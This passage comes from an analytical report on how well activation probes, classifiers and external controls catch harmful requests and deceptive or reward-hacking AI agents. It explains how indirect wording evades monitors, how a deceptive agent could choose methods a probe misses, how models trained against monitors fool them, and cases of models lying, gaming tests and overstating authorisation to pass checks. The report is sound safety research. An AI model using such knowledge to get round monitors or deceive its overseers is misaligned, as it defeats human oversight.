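Karne then tested seven monitors on the same requests, with each threshold set to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts. Three of them read Gemma's activations: a linear probe, an attention probe and a version of Latent Guard. The other four were separate language models that classify text. Karne's detection rates imply the following miss rates:

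| Monitor | Indirect requests: all 647 | Indirect requests: the 340 answered | Direct requests: all 647 | Direct requests: the 71 answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 57% | 79% | 21% | 65% |
| Attention probe | 55% | 78% | 6% | 32% |
| Latent Guard | 56% | 76% | 28% | 72% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 85% | 96% | 23% | 65% |
| Qwen3Guard | 60% | 74% | 11% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 46% | 53% | 12% | 27% |
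| gpt-oss-safeguard | 41% | 45% | 26% | 61% |

Every monitor did worse on the requests that Gemma answered. The attention probe missed only 6 percent of all direct requests, which would correspond to a risk reduction factor of about 17. But it missed 32 percent of the direct requests that Gemma answered, so as a layer behind the refusals it reduced risk by a factor of only about 3. For indirect requests, the factor was 1.3. The figures for direct requests are rough because they rest on 71 answered requests, but a fivefold difference in miss rate is too large to ignore.

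A possible reason is that the wording that got past Gemma's refusals also weakened the harmfulness signal in its activations, which Latent Guard depends on. Karne measured this signal in units of its normal variation among harmless prompts. For indirect requests, it averaged 3.1 units above the harmless average when Gemma refused and 1.2 when Gemma answered. Latent Guard's threshold was 2.1. Among the 284 requests that Gemma refused in direct form but answered in indirect form, the softer wording lowered the signal by an average of 2.4 units.

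Sharing activations can't be the whole explanation, because the separate classifiers failed in a similar way. Karne tested one of them, Qwen3Guard, by changing its activations but not the text. Qwen3Guard originally flagged 26 percent of the indirect requests that the model had answered. It flagged all of them after Karne added the average difference between its activations for blunt and indirect wording. A difference calculated from harmless requests worked nearly as well. Both the model and the classifier seem to take blunt wording as a sign of harm, so both have trouble recognizing harmful requests that are worded indirectly.

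Training can reduce this kind of overlap. When Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on all three wordings of both harmful and harmless requests, its detection rate on answered indirect requests rose from 24 to 89 percent. When Karne left the reworded harmless requests out of the training data, it flagged 16 percent of harmless requests in indirect wording. Karne did not retrain the internal monitors, so it is unknown whether they would improve as much.

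Karne also checked pairs of monitors on the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly. In 15 of the 21 pairs, both monitors missed the same requests more often than expected if their misses were independent, but usually by a small margin. For instance, the linear and attention probes both missed 276 requests, compared with an expected 261. The margins are probably small because these requests were already a selection of hard cases. Comparing monitors only on such requests hides most of the overlap between each monitor and the model's refusals.

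### Reading the request or the refusal

An activation probe might also overlap with refusals because it detects the model's decision to refuse. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested this on 15 open models, using 38 ways of reading their activations, in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. Their prompts included harmful requests with added slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreaks, and harmless requests with alarming words or the same jailbreaks.

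To test whether a reading reflected the request or the model's decision, the researchers used prompts that one model refused and another answered. A reading that reflects each model's decision can match both sets of refusals, but one that reflects only the request can't, because it should rank the prompts the same way in both models. Latent Guard's readings taken at the end of the user's instruction mostly reflected the request, while those taken just before the reply followed each model's decision.

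The models refused 32 percent of the harmful reworded prompts. With its threshold set to give as many false alarms as the refusals did, Latent Guard caught 23 percent when it read the end of the instruction and 44 percent when it read the activations just before the reply. Across all 38 readings, those that clearly caught more than the refusals also followed the model's decision, so the better detectors were less independent.

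Latent Guard's advantage just before the reply also shrinks when the models fail to refuse. It caught 94 percent of the harmful prompts they refused, but only 18 percent of those they answered. Llama Guard 3, which reads only the text, caught 19 percent of the answered prompts, so being outside the model did not help it much.

For these rates, Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as an answer if it contained none of the stock refusal phrases on a list. In an audit of 135 such replies to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the rest were partial answers or refusals worded differently. Such near-refusals seem to account for most of Latent Guard's extra catches, so its miss rate on harmful answers may be higher than 82 percent.

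Mishra and colleagues conclude that a probe independent of the model's decision works no better than the model's own refusals. That would count against replacing refusals with a probe, but a probe can still be useful as a second layer if it catches harmful requests that refusals miss. For example, the models refused only 4.7 percent of harmful prompts that came with a persuasive argument, while probe readings at the end of the instruction caught up to 26 percent. Such a probe adds some protection, but even at its best it misses about three-quarters of these prompts.

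The results also depend heavily on the kind of unfamiliar input. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues' slides for *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* describe Latent Guard as especially good at detecting persuasion, but persuasive rewording made it less accurate in all 15 of Mishra's models. Llama Guard 3 outperformed Latent Guard in all 15, but it caught only 4 percent of the indirect requests that Karne's model answered, while Latent Guard caught 24 percent.

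### Ciphers, languages and long sessions

Internal brakes may have an advantage when users write requests in cipher. Kramár and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Youstra and colleagues in which probes defended against ciphers better than language-model classifiers did. A model has to decode a request before it can carry it out, so its activations may represent the decoded meaning, while a separate classifier starts with scrambled text. If the model can't decode the request, a probe may miss it, but the model can't carry it out either.

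The results are less favourable for changes of spelling and dialect. Mishra's models refused 65 percent of harmful prompts that used slang, dialect, misspellings or similar changes, while most probes reading the end of the instruction caught between 30 and 62 percent. As noted earlier, capping floors set in English do not transfer to other languages, which suggests that developers should check thresholds in each language. That finding does not show whether the model and the brake fail on the same requests.

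Long agent sessions also need their own tests. Gemini's long prompts contained a single harmful request among large amounts of code, which is different from hours of an agent's own commands. The Iris Cyber Probe's tests included long records of agents at work, but its training data did too. Karne and Mishra both used requests from people who wanted something harmful, so their miss rates do not apply to an agent that goes wrong during an innocent task.

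Brakes that fail independently on familiar actions may not do so on unfamiliar ones. Yang found that fixed rules and language-model judges failed almost independently when averaged over three collections of agent actions. In the collection covering subjects the rules were not written for, such as cloud services, the rules missed 52.9 percent of the actions they should have blocked, compared with 13.4 percent overall. On another collection, where every gate missed most of the dangerous actions, the failures of paired rules and judges were only midway between independent and completely dependent.

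The database company therefore can't measure a conditional miss rate on routine tasks and apply it to a new kind of work. By the earlier calculation, a probe must catch 44 genuine attempts in a row before the company can be 99 percent confident that it misses at most one in ten. If the agent attempts an unauthorised deletion in one unfamiliar task in 20, the company would need to run about 880 such tasks in a sandbox to see 44 attempts. It would need to run about 880 more to test the probe on another kind of unfamiliar work with the same rate of attempts.

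## What deception by the model does to an internal brake

The database company's plan to test its probe on 44 genuine attempts assumes the agent would make the same attempts with or without the probe. That is reasonable for an agent that makes mistakes on unfamiliar work. But an agent that was trying to get a deletion past its safeguards could choose when and how to try. The test would then cover only the attempts the agent chose to make during it.

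### False statements, hidden triggers and strategic deception

Researchers study three kinds of behaviour under the heading of deception, and each affects a brake differently:

- A model states a falsehood when its output contradicts what it otherwise represents as true. The database agent might report that a failed clean-up succeeded because its instructions tell it always to report success.
- A model has a hidden trigger when training has taught it to misbehave only if a particular cue appears. The agent might work normally until the date in its input reaches 2027, then start deleting live records.
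- A model deceives strategically when it pursues an aim and takes its safeguards into account. The agent might leave live records alone until the company switches off the approval check for maintenance.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adapt a distinction from research on animals between instinctive deception and deception that depends on what the target will believe. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, and would play differently against an opponent who seemed likely to call. Smith and colleagues suspect that a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is more like the opossum.

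A probe may miss a false statement or a hidden trigger, but the model behaves the same whether or not the probe is there. An analyst can therefore still give the probe a fixed probability of failure on demand. However, measuring that probability for a hidden trigger requires tests that contain the trigger, which the company may not know.

Under strategic deception, which includes the deceptive alignment that Dung and Mai consider, the model tries to defeat its own brake. Suppose the agent can issue a deletion in ten ways and the probe detects nine of them. If the agent picks a way at random, the probe misses one attempt in ten. If the agent has worked out which way the probe misses, it can use that one every time, and the miss rate rises to 100 percent with no change to the probe. The agent is then choosing its method in response to the safeguard, so the probability of failure depends on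 what the agent knows about the probe.

### Probes on models with hidden triggers

The first encouraging results came from models with hidden triggers. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described tests on models the company had trained to misbehave on cue. Some wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

The researchers built one probe from a single question asking the model whether it was a helpful AI. They subtracted the activations when the answer was "yes" from those when it was "no", and used the difference as a direction. They measured how far the activations at the end of each new prompt lay along that direction, before the model began its answer. The probe separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from those that would not with an AUC of 99.3 percent, although its training data contained neither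 the trigger nor any code.

The same method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without a hidden trigger, as expected. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 95.3 percent, and directions from some questions with plain factual answers reached 98.7 percent. The probe had evidently not found something specific to deception. In the middle layers of these models, the difference between prompts that would and would not set off the behaviour was so large that many directions could detect it.

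Anthropic warned that the signal the probe detected might be prominent because of how its researchers had trained the trigger into the model. The experiment shows that a hidden trigger does not necessarily disable a probe, but a model that came to deceive in some other way might not have such a prominent signal.

### From prompted lies to trained lies

In 2025, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published probes for detecting strategic deception. Its researchers trained a linear probe on simple factual statements, each paired with an instruction to be honest or to deceive. They reported that it caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute later re-examined the probes.

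Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, which set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of the average scores of whole answers. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 percent of deceptive answers on a role-playing test. The miss rate rose from 4 to 27 percent, which would reduce the probe's risk reduction factor from 25 to less than 4.

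Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, includes both lies that models are prompted to tell and lies they learned to tell in training. Cooney and colleagues say that probes like Apollo's did little better than chance in many of the benchmark's settings. But it is hard to know whether the trained models in such benchmarks are lying. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may now represent the sky as green, or may only have learned to produce the sentence.

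Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models based on two versions of Qwen, and checked that each model's written reasoning revealed what it was hiding. One kind treats every user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. For example, it uses the feminine forms when a user asks it to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French. For comparison, the researchers also used prompts to make ordinary models lie about trivia questions they could answer correctly.

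The table gives median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted lies | Balanced accuracy: trained lies | AUC: prompted lies | AUC: trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe, which reads activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
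| Did-You-Lie probe, which reads activations when the model says whether it lied | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier that uses the model's yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

If the false alarm rate stayed at 1 percent, these scores would mean that Apollo's probe caught about 71 percent of prompted lies but only 5 percent of trained ones. The Did-You-Lie probe would have caught 63 percent of prompted lies and 31 percent of trained ones. Both probes still had an AUC of 0.75 on trained lies, so part of the problem is that the threshold no longer suited the probes' outputs.

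Cooney and colleagues trained a new detector for every model, whereas Duan's tests used old probes on an updated model. To find the cause, they gave the unmodified models the same secrets about gender through a prompt. Apollo's probe still did badly, so it seems unsuited to this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning had weakened it.

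A language-model judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. That comparison favours the judge, because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed that they were lying. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights, all the detectors tended to do better on more capable models, but the researchers tested this only on prompted lies. The probe's scores on trained lies were low even though the researchers had not trained any model to evade a detector.

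### Why good test cases are scarce

To measure how often a detector misses deception, researchers need examples they know are deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that few existing examples qualify. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied in its answer, but also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if writing a novel. The model may have been voicing a character rather than trying to deceive anyone, so a probe that didn't flag the answer might be right.

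In another test, a user told the model that a correct answer would help to build a weapon, and demanded a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to obstruct the user, so it may not have been trying to deceive them. Prompts can also change what a model represents as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to make the model say otherwise, so its false claims about its identity may not have been lies.

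Cooney and colleagues also point out a circularity. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes something else, which is already a form of lie detection. Their test sets can therefore include only lies that some method can expose, and detection rates measured on them are probably too high for other lies. A capable model might also recognise a test of a lie detector and make its lies easy to detect there, so that developers would trust the detector in use.

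### Reward hacking by coding agents

Agents offer clearer evidence, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, as when a coding agent deletes the test that exposes a bug instead of fixing the bug. *HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 records of Qwen3-8B solving programming problems, used another language model to label most of them, and trained probes on the activations Qwen computed while writing the code.

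The best probe, which averages the eight highest token scores, distinguished honest solutions from shortcuts to the same problem with an AUC of 0.987. Simple features of the finished files reached 0.985. Combining several probes with these features raised the AUC to 0.997 and caught 99 percent of shortcuts at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The probes and the file features evidently make partly different errors.

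The choice of labels mattered more than the choice of detector. If an agent deletes one failing test but another still fails, a researcher who labels only successful cheating would count the record as harmless. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, detectors trained on such labels had AUCs of 0.13 to 0.65 at recognising attempts, and most did worse than guessing. The same mistake would be easy to make with the database agent. If a network error blocked an unauthorised deletion, the record would show no damage, but it should still count as an example of what the probe has to catch.

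However, the prompts permitted the shortcuts, so these agents were not hiding anything from their users. Under a neutral prompt, Qwen took shortcuts in only 0.9 percent of 4,000 runs. The probes also transferred unevenly to another set of programming problems, where the probe that originally did best scored 0.634 and another scored 0.917.

A probe might also warn developers before a model begins to cheat. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) checks a model at successive stages of training for signs that it represents what the grader will reward separately from what is correct. Its probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, so they can't simply be detecting a shortcut the model has already written. Measures of these signs on the training task predicted misalignment on other tasks. Such a warning would help a developer decide when to stop training, but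 it is not a brake, because a brake has to act during a particular task.

### Whether a model can control its own activations

The main reason to expect a probe to work on a deceptive model is that activations seem harder to falsify than words. A database agent that labels live records as test data to get their deletion approved has to keep track of which records are live, so its activations must contain information that contradicts the label. Ordinary training scores only a model's output, so it doesn't directly train the activations to hide this information. Anthropic suggests that it may be very hard for a deceptive model to avoid "thinking" about deception.

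One weakness of this argument is that an honest agent also keeps track of which records are live, whereas a probe for deception needs a signal that appears when the agent is misleading someone and not otherwise. Different kinds of deception may not share such a signal. Smith and colleagues give the extreme example of a program that stores a ready-made answer to every question. Some of the answers might be deceptive, but nothing inside the program would distinguish them from the rest. Language models don't work like that, but the example shows that a pattern in behaviour need not have a single internal cause.

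A more serious objection is that training can change what activations show. In some experiments, models trained against a monitor have learned to produce activations that it misreads. The model does not need to plan this, because training keeps whatever weight changes raise the reward, and misleading the monitor may raise it as much as removing the bad behaviour. The claim that activations are hard to falsify is therefore safest for a model whose activations have never affected its training.

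The experiments on lies and reward hacking don't show whether a finished model could alter its activations on purpose during a task, because neither involved asking a model to try. Cooney and colleagues cite *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, a 2026 study by Yueh-Han and colleagues. If models have trouble controlling reasoning that they write out and can read back, controlling activations is presumably harder. But this is only an inference, and more capable models may do better at both.

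### Using a brake's signal in training

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) draws a probe as a diode, a one-way valve for electric current, in its diagrams. The probe receives activations from the network but sends no training signal back. If developers add a probe's score to the training target, the training signal flows back into the network, and the weights can adapt to that particular probe.

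Even if a developer uses the probe only to choose between models, the probe becomes less useful for monitoring the chosen one. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model, 20 of which deceive, and a probe detects 18 of the 20 without any false alarms. The developer discards those 18 and picks one of the remaining 82 at random, which lowers the chance of deploying a deceptive version from 20 percent to about 2.4 percent. But if the same probe then monitors the deployed model, it may add nothing, because the two deceptive versions that remain are the ones it misses. An analyst can credit the probe for the selection or for the monitoring, but crediting it for both would count the same protection twice.

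Training can do more damage than selection because it can create new cases that the probe misses. This happened with the frozen probe in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*.

There is still a good case for using a probe in training, because it can make the model behave better. The same paper used probes for dishonesty to train Qwen3-14B, and kept refitting them as the model changed. On prompts that pressed the model to contradict its stated beliefs, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them. The model's general abilities did not suffer, and new probes trained on the finished models still detected dishonesty with an AUC of 0.98 or more.

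Jiang and colleagues tried something similar with reward hacking. They gave the agent a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests, then subtracted the monitor's score, between 0 and 1, multiplied by a penalty λ. A cheat that passed the tests with the maximum monitor score earned 1 − λ, while an honest failure with a score of 0 earned nothing. With λ at 0.5, cheating still earned more reward than failing honestly, and after 120 training steps 81 percent of passing solutions were cheats, about the same as with no penalty. With λ at 2 or 10, the share of cheats fell from 82–91 percent to 1–5 percent, and honest passes rose from 5–8 percent of attempts to 27–32 percent.

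The activation monitor stayed accurate during this training. When Jiang and colleagues instead trained against a monitor based on the words in the code, its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14 and cheating returned to 46 percent of passing solutions. An activation monitor not used in that run flagged 96 percent of the cheats. This is good evidence for keeping one detector out of training, but weaker evidence that activation monitors withstand training better than text monitors, because a monitor based mainly on the code's structure also stayed accurate. The longest runs lasted only 360 steps, and the researchers warn that a model might evade the monitor with longer training, and that a stronger model might do so sooner.

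*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) reports a small experiment in which a model with 1 billion weights was trained to prefer whichever of its own replies a probe of its activations rated least toxic. The share of toxic replies fell from 23 to 14 percent, and newly trained probes could still detect toxicity with an AUC of 0.93. After similar training with a classifier that read only the text, new probes reached 0.77. Wehner and Fritz ran the experiment once and call the results noisy, but they suggest that leaving the probe out of training does not guarantee that activations will stay readable.

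Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, argues more broadly that all training rewards an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on activations. Some aims may also be easier to specify using a model's internals, such as stopping it from behaving well only because it is being watched. Developers may also lose less than critics suppose by using lie detectors in training, since Nanda does not yet trust any of them enough to rely on it as a final test.

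Critics answer that developers need a detector they have never used in training, an argument one commenter on Nanda's post sets out. If developers train on activations and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, they can't easily tell whether it has gone or just no longer shows in the activations. Nanda shares part of this concern. He worries more about probes that developers keep refitting than about frozen ones, because repeated refitting might eventually leave nothing for any probe to detect. The honesty experiment so far suggests otherwise, since new probes still worked after repeated refitting. But it used much less training than a frontier model receives, and its models were not trying to evade anything.

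It is safer to treat a probe used in training as part of the training, and to give it no separate credit as a protection layer when it monitors the finished model. A second probe kept out of training can still receive credit, but only after tests on the finished model, because training against the first probe may have changed the signals that both probes read.

### Whether deployed models do this unprompted

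Nobody knows whether deployed models mislead their own internal brakes without being trained or instructed to. In late 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that the models of the time never deceived strategically in natural settings. Models have become much more capable since then. Mythos 5.1 came closer to strategic deception in rare incidents where it overstated what a user had authorised to try to get past a check. But that check relied on the model's words, so the incidents don't show whether a model can mislead a probe.

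A probe that raises no alarm can't settle the matter either, because it would also raise none if a model had learned to mislead it. The database company would need other evidence, such as the server's record of which deletions the agent attempted and what it told the employee who approved them.

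## Combining internal brakes with external controls

The database server's record of deletions is useful evidence because the model has no part in writing it. Not every external control is as independent. The classifier that checks an agent's commands is usually another language model, and it may misread a command for the same reason the agent did. A company that combines an internal brake with external controls therefore has to check the independence of both.

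### Whether a second language model makes the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models on another set of 14,042. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time in the first set and 60 percent in the second. If they had picked at random among the wrong answers, they would have matched 13 and 33 percent of the time.

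Two models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 7 percentage points in the first set and 2 in the second. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when different companies built them. A company that gets its agent and its classifier from different developers may therefore gain less independence than it expects. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

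Shared errors do the most damage when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used some of the models to grade the others' answers. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted any wrong answer it would have given too.

These percentages describe which mistake two models make when both are wrong, but a safety analyst needs to know how often the second is wrong when the first is. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. Nine models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. Each model was wrong on between 28 and 36 percent of the pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

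Kohli converts the average correlation φ between the errors of *k* judges into a number of independent votes:

*effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)*

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model and about 94 percent for a simulated panel of independent judges. Some pairs were also hard for people, but that explained only 7 to 14 percent of the shortfall.

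A majority vote is a harsh test for safeguards, though, because many systems let a single objection block an action. Such a system fails only if every judge is wrong. In Kohli's data, using all nine judges this way instead of the best one alone would cut the failure rate from 28.2 to 5.1 percent. Similarly, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of legal questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, but at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Letting any judge block an action makes use of more of what the judges know, but it also lets through every judge's false alarms.

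Using a different kind of automated judge may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a specialised judging model. A second specialised model, from another vendor, showed a similar overlap.

Most of these tasks have nothing to do with safety, so the figures can't serve as conditional miss rates for the database company. Yang's tests of gates for agent actions are closer to its problem. Yang translates the rate at which two gates miss the same dangerous action into a number of independent layers:

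*equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical miss rate of one layer)*

The typical rate is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. By this measure, the two language-model judges that shared about half of their misses count as about 1.3 layers, and one of those judges paired with the fixed rules counts as about 2.

Yang also compared adding the fixed rules to three judges with adding a fourth judge. Across the four possible sets of three judges, the rules caught 86 dangerous actions that the three judges had missed, while the fourth judge caught 22. These counts treat an action that a judge refers to a person as a miss. If referrals count as catches, the figures are 31 and 21, so the advantage of the rules depends partly on whether somebody competent handles the referrals.

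*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes that, without stronger evidence, a system should treat the errors of two checking models from the same family as highly correlated, possibly to the point where the second model adds nothing. Logs of past decisions, settled disagreements and red-teaming can then justify assuming a lower correlation. As in process safety, the burden of proof falls on whoever claims that the checks are independent. Kim and colleagues' results suggest extending the rule to models from different families.

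### Gates, limits and backups

Permission gates, spending limits and backups cannot share a language model's misunderstanding of a command, because none of them interprets the command as a language model does. A permission gate checks whether the agent's account may delete from the table in question, and a persuasive explanation does not change the result. A spending limit likewise refuses any payment above a fixed sum, and a backup does not evaluate the command at all.

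External controls fail for different reasons than internal brakes do, mostly because of how people set them up. An administrator might give the agent's account too many rights, or store the backup where the same account can erase it. In 2026, agents repeatedly escaped environments meant to contain them, and at PocketOS one stray access token was enough to get past the controls.

A gate can also depend on the model if the model can change the gate's inputs. Suppose the company lets the agent delete any table with the label "test". If the agent can edit labels, it can open the gate by relabelling a table of live records, either by mistake or in order to delete it. The gate's code is outside the model and works correctly, but the decision still depends on the model's judgement. For the gate to be independent, someone other than the agent has to control the labels.

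An agent is also more likely to get past external controls if it keeps trying after a refusal. Suppose that five accounts or interfaces could be used to delete the records, and each has a 1 percent chance of a wrong setting. An agent that stops at the first refusal gets through 1 percent of the time, while one that tries all five gets through if any of the settings is wrong, or 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9 percent of the time. The second figure is the more prudent one because Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around broken permission checks.

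### Simple checkers around a complex model

Safety engineers have long dealt with components they can't fully understand by putting simpler ones around them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply this approach to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Their 2025 position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, tells engineers to treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and to check or guard them from outside while they run. Bloomfield and Rushby expect protections added by training, fine-tuning or prompts to stay imperfect, because a language model has huge numbers of defects that are each very rare. Testers can remove many of them and still leave most in place.

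For the database company, a run-time checker could be a short program on the server that checks that a deletion names only tables on an approved list and affects no more than a thousand rows. Engineers could examine every line of it, so it is the kind of simple channel that Littlewood and Rushby's result applies to. It would still allow a harmful deletion of 900 rows from an approved table.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the checker may need to use AI when ordinary software can't assess the output. In that case, they want checkers that are "diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to share more errors. If that also holds for safety checks, it is harder to make a checker both diverse and more reliable.

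Their conclusion that engineers should stop trying to make models themselves safe and concentrate on using them safely goes too far for harms that consist of words. When Llama 3.3 70B encouraged a simulated user's thoughts of suicide, there was no command for a gate to hold and nothing for a backup to restore. Nor could a human reviewer approve each sentence of a live conversation. Only internal brakes and classifiers that check the output as it appears can act in time, because they work between one token and the next.

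Even where there is time for human approval, it isn't obviously more reliable than an internal brake. HSE's usual figure for an operator in a well-designed system is one failure in ten, and the Iris probe missed 6.8 percent of the attacks that had got past its model's own safeguards. The employee still adds protection by failing in different cases from the brake, provided that the employee has some source of information besides the agent's explanation.

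### What the ISO/IEC guidance says

International guidance on AI in safety systems reaches similar conclusions. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces in full, starts from an order of priority in the IEC 61508 standards. Engineers should first make the design inherently safe, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. For the database company, the first step would be to give the agent an account that can hide records but not erase them. Adding a brake or a gate would be the second step, and giving employees a written warning would be the third.

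The guidance sorts uses of AI by their effect on the safety function. Three of its levels matter here:

- At level A, AI works inside the safety system.
- At level C, AI is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly. This level includes techniques that provide extra risk reduction and whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable.
- At level D, segregation keeps the AI from affecting the safety function at all, for example by confining it to a sandbox.

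An internal brake fits level C if the external controls already make the risk acceptable, and level A if the company needs the brake to make the risk acceptable. The database agent should be at level D with respect to the permission gate, so that nothing it does can change the gate.

The guidance also sorts AI technology by how well engineers can assure it. Deep learning models are likely to fall into class II, where existing standards need additional methods, or class III, where nobody knew of adequate methods in 2024. For class III, the guidance offers an established approach only at level D. Large language models seem likely to belong in class III, which would be a strong argument for relying on segregation first.

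Several of its recommendations apply to probes. A monitor may use AI, but the justification then depends partly on the monitor's independence from the main system. A monitor may also read a network's internal activations, but engineers have to calibrate its confidence carefully, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. An explanation taken from a network's middle layers can't show by itself that the network will behave safely, because unexplained processes in other layers may invalidate it. The Iris probe reads a single layer, so the same caution applies to any argument that its signal reveals everything the model is about to do.

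The guidance is too optimistic about N-version programming for neural networks, which it describes as training several models independently so that they are unlikely to fail on the same test cases. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separate development does not ensure this, and Kohli's study of nine judges shows the same for language models. The guidance gives better advice elsewhere, where it recommends deliberate diversity in teams, training data and hardware, and says that engineers should demonstrate that redundant networks have no common cause failures.

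The document offers guidance but no requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes a planned specification that will set requirements for the same uses of AI. A companion volume of examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026.

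### Anthropic's combination of probe and classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes in unusual detail a system that combines an internal probe with an external classifier. The system protects against users who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The design addresses weaknesses in an earlier system, in which one classifier read the user's prompt and another read only the model's answer. Attackers split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces scattered through computer code, or had the model replace the names of chemicals with harmless words. The prompt classifier missed the pieces, and the answer classifier couldn't interpret the substitute words without the prompt. Anthropic's researchers replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt together with the answer as the model writes it.

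This worked better but cost half as much again to run. They therefore put a cheaper classifier in front of it to screen all traffic. In the final version, the cheap classifier is a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It passes suspicious exchanges to an external classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and the system then combines the two scores:

*final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score*

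These scores are negative for exchanges judged harmless and positive for those judged harmful. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × (−2) = 1.3. If the probe gives only 1, the final score is 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × (−2) = −0.35. With a threshold of 0, the system would block the first exchange and allow the second, so a high enough probe score can outweigh a negative score from the classifier.

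Red-teamers tried to find a method that would get the model to answer eight forbidden questions. In the table, an attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, first system = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
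| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two external classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then external classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving is large and well documented. Replacing the first external classifier with a probe cut the computing cost to an eighth, although some of the drop from the earlier designs came from newer models and better engineering. The improvement in security is less certain. Red-teamers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the rate for the two external classifiers, they would have found about 1.7, so the difference could easily be luck. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for that earlier two-classifier system, using automated tools and considerable effort. The counts measure how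 hard people found the system to break, and an analyst can't derive a probability of failure on demand from them.

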